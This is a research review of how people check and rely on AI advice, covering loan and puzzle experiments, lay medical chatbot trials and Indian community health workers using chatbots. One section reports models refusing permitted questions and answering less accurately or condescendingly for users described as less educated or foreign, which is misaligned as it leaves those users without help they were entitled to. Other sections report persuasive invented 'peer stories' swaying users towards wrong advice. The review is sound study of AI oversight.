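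In a second experiment, 248 other people each saw all three analogies. They were far less familiar with French trains (1.7 on a scale of 1 to 6) than with weather forecasts (5.1), but they relied on the system to the same extent whichever analogy they read. Self-rated numeracy had almost no correlation with switching to the system's answer (−0.05).

He and colleagues conclude that better understanding of an accuracy figure doesn't necessarily lead to better reliance. This is probably true, but they measured only how well participants felt they understood the system, not whether they could say what 75% accuracy meant for the next case. In the first experiment, participants familiar with their analogy rated their understanding at 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 to 3.0 for those unfamiliar with it. Some analogies may have misled people. One participant found weather forecasts "to be wrong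 most of the time" and thought the same of the system.

### Whether people overrated themselves

The researchers argue that people used the system too little because they overestimated their skill at judging loans. People did use it too little. If participants were right 43% of the time before seeing the advice, as in the pilot, the system was right in about three quarters of disagreements, but participants switched to its answer in only about 42% of them. Someone who believed they were as accurate as the system might behave roughly this way, since they would have no reason to prefer either answer.

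Other work supports part of this explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 trials in which 27 people at first disagreed with an AI. They adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. He and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people relied more on a system after seeing its performance and their own.

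But He and colleagues never asked participants how accurate they thought they were, so they could not show that anyone overestimated their own accuracy. About half of the errors came from accepting wrong advice. Overconfidence can explain those errors only where people had already made the same mistake themselves. The researchers also suggest that more numerate people relied on the system less because of an illusion of competence. The table shows at most a slight tendency for more numerate people to rely on it less, and the researchers elsewhere decline to draw conclusions from that tendency.

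A general habit of giving advice too little weight could explain the underuse just as well. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people usually move their estimates only 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice, when going halfway would make them more accurate. A summary of a more recent study, University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, similarly reports that 89 people with seven artificial advisers used the advice less than they could have. Overconfidence may be one cause of this habit, which isn't specific to AI, loans or percentages.

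### Studies that tested numeracy

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dzieżyk, Hetmańczuk and Traczyk, 2020) tested numeracy rather than relying on self-ratings alone. In two studies, with 100 and 181 Polish adults, participants estimated how real 15-year-olds had ranked on a mathematics test, using facts such as how often each pupil played online games. For each of 30 pupils, they could make their own estimate or use a statistical model's prediction. The researchers told them beforehand that the model was typically off by 20 percentiles (places on a ranking from 0 to 100).

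Participants chose the model only 33% of the time in the first study and 31% in the second, although using it reduced the average error by about 6.5 percentiles. Participants who scored higher on the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four questions on probability and risk, used it less. Each extra correct answer lowered the odds of choosing the model by about 25% in the first study and 30% in the second. The evidence is moderately strong, with an estimated 97% probability of a negative relationship in each study.

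The more numerate participants had no good reason to avoid the model, because their own estimates were no more accurate than other people's. The researchers suggest that they were gambling, giving up a reliably mediocre model for the chance of a nearly perfect answer of their own. In the second study, participants also rated their own numeracy, and these ratings were not clearly related to use of the model. Whether numeracy appears to have an effect can therefore depend on how it is measured, even in the same people, which is a reason not to read too much into the lack of an effect in the loan experiments.

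Logg and colleagues found the opposite relationship. In one of their experiments, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their own. The researchers told half of them that the 163-pound estimate came from an algorithm. In that group, people who scored higher on an 11-question numeracy test moved further towards the advice, though the correlation was weak (0.21). The researchers found no significant correlation among those who thought the estimate came from other people.

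The difference may arise because participants in the weight experiment saw the advice and could move part of the way towards it, while those in the Polish studies had to give up their own estimate before they saw the model's. But none of these studies shows whether numerate people can spot bad advice. The algorithm's advice was close to the man's actual weight of 164 pounds, so following it was not a mistake, and the Polish participants never saw a prediction that they could reject.

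The most relevant result comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*. They gave each of 192 people four difficult two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants answered alone, discussed the question with an LLM and then answered again. They knew that the LLM was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

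People with higher scores on a numeracy test got somewhat more questions right (a correlation of 0.25), but numeracy no longer predicted accuracy once the analysis included other factors such as the topic. Numeracy also did not significantly predict how far people moved towards the LLM's answer. On the question the LLM got wrong, 120 of the 192 participants did not reach the right answer. User oversight depends on resisting the LLM when it is wrong, but the researchers did not report whether more numerate participants were better at this on that question.

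### Confidence in each answer

A confidence score for each answer should be more useful than an overall accuracy rate, because it can warn users which answers are most likely to be wrong. Whether it does depends on calibration, which is how well the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), examined this with 184 adults.

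Each participant tried 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw a suggested answer to each, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The researchers scripted the "AI" to be right on ten puzzles. They treated a label as well calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and as badly calibrated if it was the reverse.

Well-calibrated advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points, while badly calibrated advice raised it by only 2. People were more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong suggestion if the suggestion was labelled "high". When a right suggestion was labelled "low", they mostly kept their wrong answer.

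These results show that people follow confidence labels, but not that they can judge whether the labels are reliable. In a single session, everyone saw high and low labels that were well calibrated for eight puzzles and badly calibrated for seven. The labels were therefore almost useless as a guide, yet they still influenced people. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap between 20 and 2 points.

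Fregosi and colleagues described confidence in words because people interpret percentages differently. Some earlier studies treated 75% confidence as high and others as medium. Words are probably easier for users with weak numeracy, but the researchers measured neither numeracy nor reasoning ability, so they can't show who benefits most. Labels also can't help if the underlying confidence is unreliable, which is a concern with LLMs. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the confidence these models report depends more on their commitment to an answer than on whether it is right.

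Giving people more detail about the advice can also raise their accuracy without making them better at catching errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this with an AI that was right in 75% of trials, showing some participants a breakdown of its advice, an explanation or both. People correctly followed or overrode the AI in 62% of trials with the plain advice and 67% with both additions, below the 75% they would have reached by always following it. Those who saw both additions did better because they followed the AI more often, but they were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all the groups, people accepted about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, a gap of 11 percentage points.

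### The people missing from the samples

Online samples are poorly suited to studying the effects of very low numeracy. In the study by He and colleagues, participants needed good English and an approval rate of at least 90% on their previous Prolific work. Recchia and colleagues required a 97% approval rate and a desktop or laptop computer. People who struggle with forms, screens or written instructions are unlikely to qualify.

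The average participant in the first loan experiment rated their numeracy at 4.48 out of 6. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the "lowest quarter" included people who rated themselves at almost 4, which is above the middle of the scale. The Berlin test used by Dzieżyk and colleagues doesn't distinguish between levels of low numeracy. Participants averaged fewer than two correct answers out of four, and someone who scored zero could be just rusty on probability or unable to work out 10% of a bill.

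The studies therefore mostly compare people who can read a percentage with people who can also do more with it, so they don't show that very low numeracy is harmless. Someone who can't tell whether 75% is better than 60% doesn't get the information that the loan participants had and ignored. This gap in the evidence may not matter much for accuracy figures as a safeguard, because the figure didn't improve decisions even among people who were comfortable with numbers. It matters more for confidence labels, which did change what people did. Researchers have not yet tested whether adults with very low numeracy use these labels in the same way, or accept more wrong advice when they have them.

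## Members of the public using chatbots for medical scenarios

Unlike participants in the loan and aircraft experiments, chatbot users have to ask for advice, and leaving out an important detail can produce a wrong answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 British adults worked through medical scenarios, and most participants used an LLM. The models named a relevant illness almost every time when they received the whole scenario, but participants using them did so only about a third of the time, less often than participants without an LLM.

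*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other professional.

### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

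The researchers recruited participants through Prolific between August and October 2024, aiming for a sample that matched the adult population. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

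Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they thought relevant. Each person did up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in chats with participants | Participants who used it named one |
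|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users, which implies a success rate below 48%. The control group was also better at naming the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The result might differ in a country without a free, well-known health website like the NHS's.

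The gap is smaller for the choice of action. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Someone who always copied the model's choice would still have been wrong in over 40% of cases. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so longer answers were more likely to be marked correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for all the relevant ones may well have named more. But the control group answered the same question under the same scoring, so the scoring can't easily explain why that group did better than the LLM users.

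### How the right answers got lost

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of the chats, compared with 94.9% when the models had the full scenario. At most half of the chats that mentioned one could have led the participant to name it. More of the drop in accuracy therefore came after the model had given a useful answer than before.

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about a pain without saying where it was, how bad it was or how often it came.

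A single detail could change the advice a user received. Two participants described the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It correctly advised emergency care for the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers treat this as an example of how inconsistent LLMs are, which is fair, since a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming even without a sudden onset. But the second participant had also left out a fact that a doctor would have asked about.

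The woman with the paracetamol syrup faces the same difficulty. She has no reason to mention the syrup's strength unless she already knows that syrups differ, and she would need the same knowledge to suspect the answer. Users who leave out a crucial detail may therefore often fail to notice the resulting mistake.

Some participants narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" The models also made mistakes. One reply focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. In another chat, the model recommended calling part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. A British user with no medical knowledge could catch that error, but not most of the others.

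Chatbots could reduce the problem by asking users for missing information. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a "Wayfinding AI" that asked specific clarifying questions in 96% of conversations, which an ordinary chatbot rarely did in its first reply. Americans who tried both on their own health questions found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better at understanding their goals, but their preference doesn't show that they made better decisions with it. Answering clarifying questions also takes some skill, though probably less than knowing what to mention unprompted.

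Developers can't easily find these problems by testing with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an LLM playing a patient with no medical knowledge, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people. Their success rates for particular scenarios were also unrelated to those of the human participants.

### What users kept

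Participants in the trial judged the models' suggestions only slightly better than chance. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, less than five percentage points more than if they had picked suggestions at random.

The average chat contained 0.75 correct suggestions and 1.46 wrong ones, and the average final answer contained 0.51 correct conditions and 0.82 wrong ones. If every condition in the final answers came from the chat, participants kept about 69% of the correct suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones, which gives a rough discernment of about 0.13. The students in Skitka's flight simulator scored 0.29, with contrary evidence on their screens.

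The instruction to name all relevant conditions may have discouraged people from being selective. They still dropped about 40% of the models' suggestions, including many correct ones. Some of the suggestions counted as wrong were probably reasonable conditions to consider that the doctors hadn't listed. Keeping one of those is less serious than believing a wrong dose.

Some people without medical training did catch mistakes. In one chat about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the user steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion. Another participant appeared to withhold some symptoms on purpose, then used them to test the conditions the model had suggested. This is a clever check because a correct diagnosis should also fit symptoms left out of the chat. Others gave weaker reasons for their choices, such as "the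 AI seemed pretty confident". The researchers don't say how common successful corrections were, and 30 transcripts are too few to estimate it.

The GPT-4o group was more likely than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, even though the control group had done better at naming conditions. Participants couldn't see how the other group had done, and people who use a chatbot at home can't make that comparison either.

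People using chatbots at home can check the answers elsewhere, but many don't. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people on Prolific, of whom 63 had used LLM chatbots for health information. Of those 63, only 12 said they cross-checked the chatbot's answers, while 30 said they followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so people may be more cautious about following a chatbot's advice but less careful about checking it.

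Bean and colleagues did not test participants' literacy, numeracy or digital skill. They asked them to report their education, English fluency, internet habits, medical expertise and experience with LLMs. The article refers to supplementary tables for tests of whether these factors confounded the results, but does not itself break down the results by education or digital skill. As in the loan experiments, the participants came from Prolific, so few are likely to have had very weak skills.

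### People who depend on AI

One trial did give people a reliable source to check against. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed participants real discharge instructions, which tell patients what to do after leaving hospital, next to a version written by GPT-4o. Half saw a faithful version, and the other half saw one with critical medical details wrong in three places, or six in a second experiment. Participants then rated their trust in the AI's version from 1 to 5.

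The researchers measured learned dependency, the habit of turning to AI to solve problems, by asking people to rate themselves. They ran the first experiment with 338 American students and the second with 563 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In both, people trusted correct versions more than altered ones, but the difference was smaller among those who reported more dependency.

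In the second experiment, the trust gap between correct and altered versions is roughly

0.203 − 0.459d

where d is how many points a person's dependency score lies above the average. At average dependency, people therefore trusted a correct version only 0.2 points more than one with six errors. The gap disappears at d = 0.44, less than half a point above average. Beyond that, the formula has people trusting the altered version more, which may just be a result of fitting a straight line. In the student experiment, the gap also narrowed as dependency rose, but it never reached zero on the scale.

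Some participants saw the important passages in bold. In the second experiment, the bold passages included all six errors in the altered version. The bold text made no significant difference, even though participants only had to compare those passages with the original beside them. Bold type shows people where to look but doesn't indicate that anything is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues suggest testing stronger measures, such as showing how uncertain the AI is.

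The trial does not show that depending on AI makes people worse at checking it. The researchers could not randomly assign dependency, and people may come to depend on AI because they are bad at spotting errors. The measures of trust and dependency also overlap. In the second experiment, the trust scale included the statement "I trust AI tools", which a habitual user would probably agree with whatever the summary said. People who tend to agree with any statement would produce the same pattern, although only about 1% of participants gave the same response to every item.

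The trial also did not measure any of the basic skills. More than 95% of the workers had a bachelor's degree or higher, so the weak results came from an educated sample. The trial recorded workers' trust rather than their decisions, and some who gave the altered version a middling score might have followed the hospital's instructions anyway.

### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ all date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users will. There is little evidence yet either way. A large trial with 2025 models, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 adults. The university reports that it ran from April to July 2025. The registry entry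 lists it as completed but gives no results.

Each participant in that trial read one of 48 short medical cases, guessed up to three causes and chose how soon to seek care. They then used DeepSeek's v3 model, its r1 model or a search engine, and answered again. Recording a first guess improves on the British trial because it lets researchers measure how often people give up a right answer for a wrong suggestion. But the researchers excluded anyone who gave answers such as "don't know", or whose past survey work on the recruitment platform fell below a set standard. These rules probably removed many of the people who find chatbots hardest to use.

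Other studies tested newer models without human users. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, giving each model every case ten times. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were not better overall, though reasoning models had become better at recognising when self-care was enough.

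*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested a consumer health version of ChatGPT on 30 clinical scenarios, each written with and without findings such as laboratory results. *CARE-Bench* reports that the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) notes that in borderline cases, the advice often changed, mostly becoming less urgent, if the prompt mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms.

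*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a response to that test, argues that the test's exam-style questions caused some of the failures. It compared how several recent models answered exam-style questions and messages written as a patient might write them. The argument is plausible, but the comparison also changed the general instructions given to the models, so it can't isolate the effect of the format. Neither test shows whether people using these models would notice bad advice.

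### Answers that depend on who asks

The quality of an answer may also depend on what the model is told about the user. The original version of *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. It compared the models' answers to each question alone with their answers when a short biography of an invented user came first. One user was a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Another was Alexei, from a small Russian village with "not much school there", who fishes and repairs old cars.

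These users differed in their style of English as well as their education. To isolate the effect of education, the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies that were almost identical in language and hobbies. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly with these biographies.

| Biography before the question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
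| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse for the less educated American and far worse for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's scores did not differ significantly, but with another set of biographies, its score on the science questions fell by two to three points for all six less educated users. Llama 3 did worse with any biography than with none, even that of the highly educated American, so its results are little evidence of an effect of education.

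Some of the fall in Claude's score comes from refusals, which counted as failures to answer correctly. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. Many refusals were condescending. In one, Claude told the user that the subject seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". A refusal is unfair to the user but easier to notice than a wrong answer, and the scores count both the same way.

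Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the models learned prejudices from their training data. Another possible cause is training on people's ratings of the models' answers. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model could learn from this to give less educated users less accurate answers. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

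Unequal accuracy would matter for user oversight because it would multiply the effect of weak checking. Suppose one person receives 5 wrong answers in every 100 and accepts half of them, while another receives 10 and accepts three quarters. The first person acts on 2.5 errors and the second on 7.5, which is three times as many, although the second received only twice as many wrong answers. These numbers are hypothetical, and no study here measured both how many errors people with weak skills receive and what share they accept.

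Real users rarely introduce themselves with a biography, and the researchers acknowledge that the ones they used were caricatures. But they point out that ChatGPT can remember details about a user from earlier conversations. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in March 2026, though its results are for models from 2024. The results therefore don't show whether current models treat the same users as badly or whether the problem has gone away.

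Later work doesn't always find the same pattern. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) asked two models to predict drug side effects for patients with different social backgrounds. One of them, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, was more accurate for patients described as having less education than for those described as having a postgraduate degree. The direction of the difference may therefore depend on the model and the task.

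The way people write affects the answer they get, even if they say nothing about themselves. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, made 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help, varying the fluency of the English, and gave them to 34 models. Spelling mistakes didn't carry over into the replies, but the models imitated the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request. The least fluent requests received substantially worse answers than the most fluent. This is better evidence about ordinary use than the invented biographies, though a model that copies a writer's style in a letter won't necessarily make more mistakes about medicine.

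People who struggle with English could write in their own language, but chatbots may be less reliable in some languages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, cites a finding that LLMs trained mostly on English make more errors and are less safe in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. A Burmese speaker in Britain may therefore have to choose between an English answer that is hard for her to check and a Burmese one that is more likely to be wrong.

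## Community health workers in rural India

India has about a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, women who provide basic health care in their own villages. They typically have a high-school education and, according to Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), two to four weeks of training. In an experiment with 61 ASHAs, they followed 59% of a chatbot's wrong answers to routine questions from their own training. They followed nine in ten wrong answers when the chatbot told stories about other ASHAs, and about one in ten when it spoke on behalf of the health department. Two projects, in India and Ghana, have assigned part of the checking to people with more training, but neither has measured how many errors those people miss.

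Each ASHA serves around 1,000 people. She visits pregnant women, tracks vaccinations, hands out contraceptives and advises families. Her supervisor is an auxiliary nurse-midwife, who has 18 months of training and covers several villages, so an ASHA with a question often has nobody nearby to ask. This lack of nearby help makes a chatbot attractive but also makes its errors harder to catch.

### Four voices for the same advice

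*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) reports on the experiment, which took place in rural Rajasthan in August 2024. On average, the ASHAs were 41 years old and had done the job for 15 years. About 13% had gone no further than middle school, 69% had completed middle or high school, and 18% had a degree. None had used an LLM chatbot before. The researchers recorded schooling but did not test reading, numeracy, digital skill or knowledge of AI. They read the instructions aloud, which made the task easier for weak readers than using a chatbot alone would be.

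Each ASHA looked at four mocked-up WhatsApp exchanges, in which a health worker asked a question and a chatbot answered, and said whether she would follow the advice. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Two of the four questions, such as when to give the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, had a clear answer in the official protocol. The other two were ambiguous because the protocol's answer was hard to carry out in a village. In one of these, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. The right advice is to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice is to stop.

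The chatbot came in four versions. A neutral one stated only the advice. Another described what most ASHAs in the area did ("84% ASHAs in your block give BCG at birth"). A third told a story about a named or local colleague, and the last presented the advice as coming from the health department and cited its guidelines.

Wadhwa and colleagues report percentages, and the counts in this table reproduce all of them.

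| Voice | Clear cases: right answers followed | Clear cases: wrong answers followed | Ambiguous cases: right answers followed | Ambiguous cases: wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 (82%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 14 (86%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| "84% of ASHAs" | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Peer story | 9 of 12 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 16 (94%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
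| Health department | 19 of 21 (90%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| All | 50 of 59 (85%) | 37 of 63 (59%) | 53 of 62 (85%) | 37 of 60 (62%) |

Across all four voices, the ASHAs' discernment was 0.26 in clear cases and 0.24 in ambiguous ones. The researchers conclude that ambiguity weakened the ASHAs' judgment, but a gap of 0.02 is far too small to show that in a study of this size. Their poor performance in the clear cases is more surprising, because the questions came from the government's training course and these women had been giving such advice for years.

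### Whether it pays for an ASHA to check

Suppose an ASHA uses a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and judges its answers as the women in the experiment judged the clear cases. Out of 100 answers, she would catch about 4 of the 10 wrong ones and reject about 14 of the 90 right ones. By the break-even condition, her checking does more good than harm only if acting on a wrong answer costs more than 3.3 times as much as rejecting a right one:

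9 × (0.153 / 0.413) ≈ 3.3

Here 9 is the odds that an answer is right, 0.153 is the share of right answers she rejects, and 0.413 is the share of wrong answers she rejects.

Wadhwa and colleagues argue that accepting wrong advice is usually a more serious mistake than rejecting correct advice. An ASHA who rejects a correct answer can still rely on her training, supervisor and colleagues, while one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. For doses, accepting a wrong answer is probably well over 3.3 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, so her checking is worthwhile.

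The argument is weaker when an ASHA has only two options. If the chatbot rightly tells her to keep counselling a family about a hospital birth and she rejects the advice, she stops counselling. She would also stop if the chatbot wrongly told her to and she accepted, so the two mistakes have the same result. On questions like this, an ASHA who checked the answers using her own judgment would act correctly about 80 times in 100, compared with 90 if she followed every answer. She would do better to check with somebody else than to rely on her own judgment of the message.

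These figures assume she would judge a mostly reliable chatbot the same way as one that was wrong half the time. But she might become less careful, because she would see fewer errors.

### Why the voice made a difference

When the ASHAs compared the versions in pairs, they preferred the peer-story version in 53 of its 61 comparisons and the health department's in 11. Yet across both kinds of case, they followed 34 of the 36 wrong answers in peer stories and only 2 of the 25 from the health department.

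With the peer story, the ASHAs' discernment was slightly negative (−0.09), so they would gain nothing by checking. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would do better to believe all its stories or ignore them all, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. With the department's voice, their discernment was 0.82, and checking would help as long as accepting a wrong answer did about as much harm as rejecting a right one.

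The department's result rests on very few answers. Following one wrong answer out of eleven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. Two out of 25 narrows the range to between 1% and 26%, still well below the 55% for the neutral voice. The paper gives the same regression results for ambiguous and clear cases, and they fit only the clear-case counts. A separate Fisher's exact test on the ambiguous counts suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the department's voice and the neutral one about once in 70 tries. The effect is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. The study also used only five questions of each kind and did not balance them perfectly across the voices, so the department may have had some of the more obvious errors.

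In interviews, ASHAs said they read the chatbot's friendly and official styles differently. One said of the friendly style, "I didn't stop to think. It was just a quick yes." Another already knew the right answer to a question but noticed the chatbot's mistake only because the official style made her slow down and compare.

When the ASHAs were unsure, they treated the colleague's story as evidence. One woman read that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard this and found it confusing. But the chatbot said that an ASHA from her own health centre had given the same advice, so she agreed, thinking it might be an update that her training had not covered. She had suspected an error, which is often the hardest step in catching one, but dropped her suspicion because of the story.

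Wadhwa and colleagues point out that ASHAs are usually right to trust one another, because they know what families will accept and which referrals will work. A real colleague also has to face the consequences if her advice goes wrong. When a chatbot invents a colleague, its advice gains the same credibility without that accountability.

The voices also made different claims, though the researchers describe the content as identical. "An ASHA at your health centre stopped counselling when the family resisted" could well be true, even if the ASHA shouldn't have stopped. "The guidelines say that ASHAs should not insist" is about rules that every ASHA has studied, so a user can compare it with what she remembers. That may explain much of the department's advantage. If so, an official voice would help less with users without that training, such as a mother who can't notice that a chatbot has misquoted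 a guideline on paracetamol because she has never read it.

Official language also has drawbacks. One ASHA complained of "long, hard to read paragraphs", which would be harder still for someone who reads slowly. Others said a friendly chatbot would let them ask about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. One had stopped asking her supervisor about mistakes after he scolded her in front of 15 other ASHAs for entering 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100. If official language also discourages her from asking the chatbot, she may have no source to check against.

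Wadhwa and colleagues suggest switching between voices, with peer stories for general learning and an official voice with a guideline citation for doses and referrals. They also propose combining the two by ending a colleague's story with what the guidelines say. They have not tested either idea. The combination looks risky because a wrong answer could then appear to have the support of both a friendly colleague and the government.

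### What health workers expect of AI

Earlier interviews help explain why ASHAs might accept a machine's advice so readily. In 2020, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues showed 21 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh a short video of an app that diagnoses pneumonia using a phone's camera (*It cannot do all of my work*, 2021). The workers knew very little about AI and often assumed the machine's expertise was greater than their own, although the video included a warning that the app sometimes made mistakes.

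In a later paper, *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write that the health workers in the first study saw AI as infallible. This slightly overstates the finding, because those workers expected mistakes and thought they could catch them, usually by running the app again until it gave the diagnosis they believed was correct.

Running the app again is a poor way to check its answer. If something about the image caused an error, the app may well repeat it. If its answers vary, the worker will stop at the one that matches her first opinion, whether or not that opinion was right. In practice she has then ignored the app, but she may be more confident in her opinion because the app's final answer matched it.

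The later study had 35 health workers photograph a yellow-tinted baby doll with a mock app, which gave a preset diagnosis of moderate or severe jaundice. The workers took the result as a definite decision, and some doubted their own expertise when the app disagreed with them. The app also showed coloured diagrams of what had influenced its prediction, which many workers misread as descriptions of the symptoms of jaundice. The workers still wanted the diagrams in future tools, partly because they thought patients would trust the app and the health workers more. The study shows that workers misunderstood the app, but it did not measure how often they rejected wrong diagnoses, so it gives no rate of overreliance.

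### ASHABot and its nurse-midwives

If ASHAs can't reliably catch errors, someone with more training could check the answers for them. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues tried a limited version of this in *ASHABot* (2025), with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan's Salumbar district. The researchers recorded the schooling of the 18 ASHAs they interviewed but did not test their skills. Most of the 18 had finished at least twelfth grade.

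An ASHA sends ASHABot a question on WhatsApp by typing, speaking or tapping a suggested question. The software looks for relevant passages in government manuals and other documents that doctors have selected, and GPT-4 writes an answer from them. If it finds nothing suitable, ASHABot replies "I don't know" and passes the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three give relevant replies, the software sends the majority answer to the ASHA. Doctors on the research team approve additions to the documents so the chatbot can answer the same question next time.

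The nurse-midwives therefore see only the questions that ASHABot can't answer. If it gives a fluent wrong answer, only the ASHA is there to notice. An earlier system on the same software, for cataract patients, sent every answer to an expert to verify. Ramjee and colleagues dropped that step because nurse-midwives were already overstretched.

Even the reduced workload was too much for the nurse-midwives. Over 107 days, ASHAs sent 1,612 clinical questions, of which ASHABot answered 1,348 and forwarded 264. It sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, about 26 per forwarded question, and they agreed to only 22%. An individual reply took 31 hours on average. Only 19 of the 264 questions, or 7%, reached a majority answer, after an average of 59 hours. By then the ASHA had usually found an answer elsewhere.

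The nurse-midwives gave several reasons for not replying. The work was unpaid, and some of the questions seemed too basic. Some feared that a wrong answer, or an admission that they didn't know, would count against them. Others lacked information they needed, such as whether a question about a dose concerned a mother or a newborn, and the system gave them no way to ask.

If each clinical question had gone to only one nurse-midwife, each nurse-midwife would have received about one question a day, instead of the four requests a day they actually received. Better routing could therefore have made full review possible in theory, but the delay would remain, and an ASHA in a patient's home can't wait 31 hours to learn whether an answer is safe to use.

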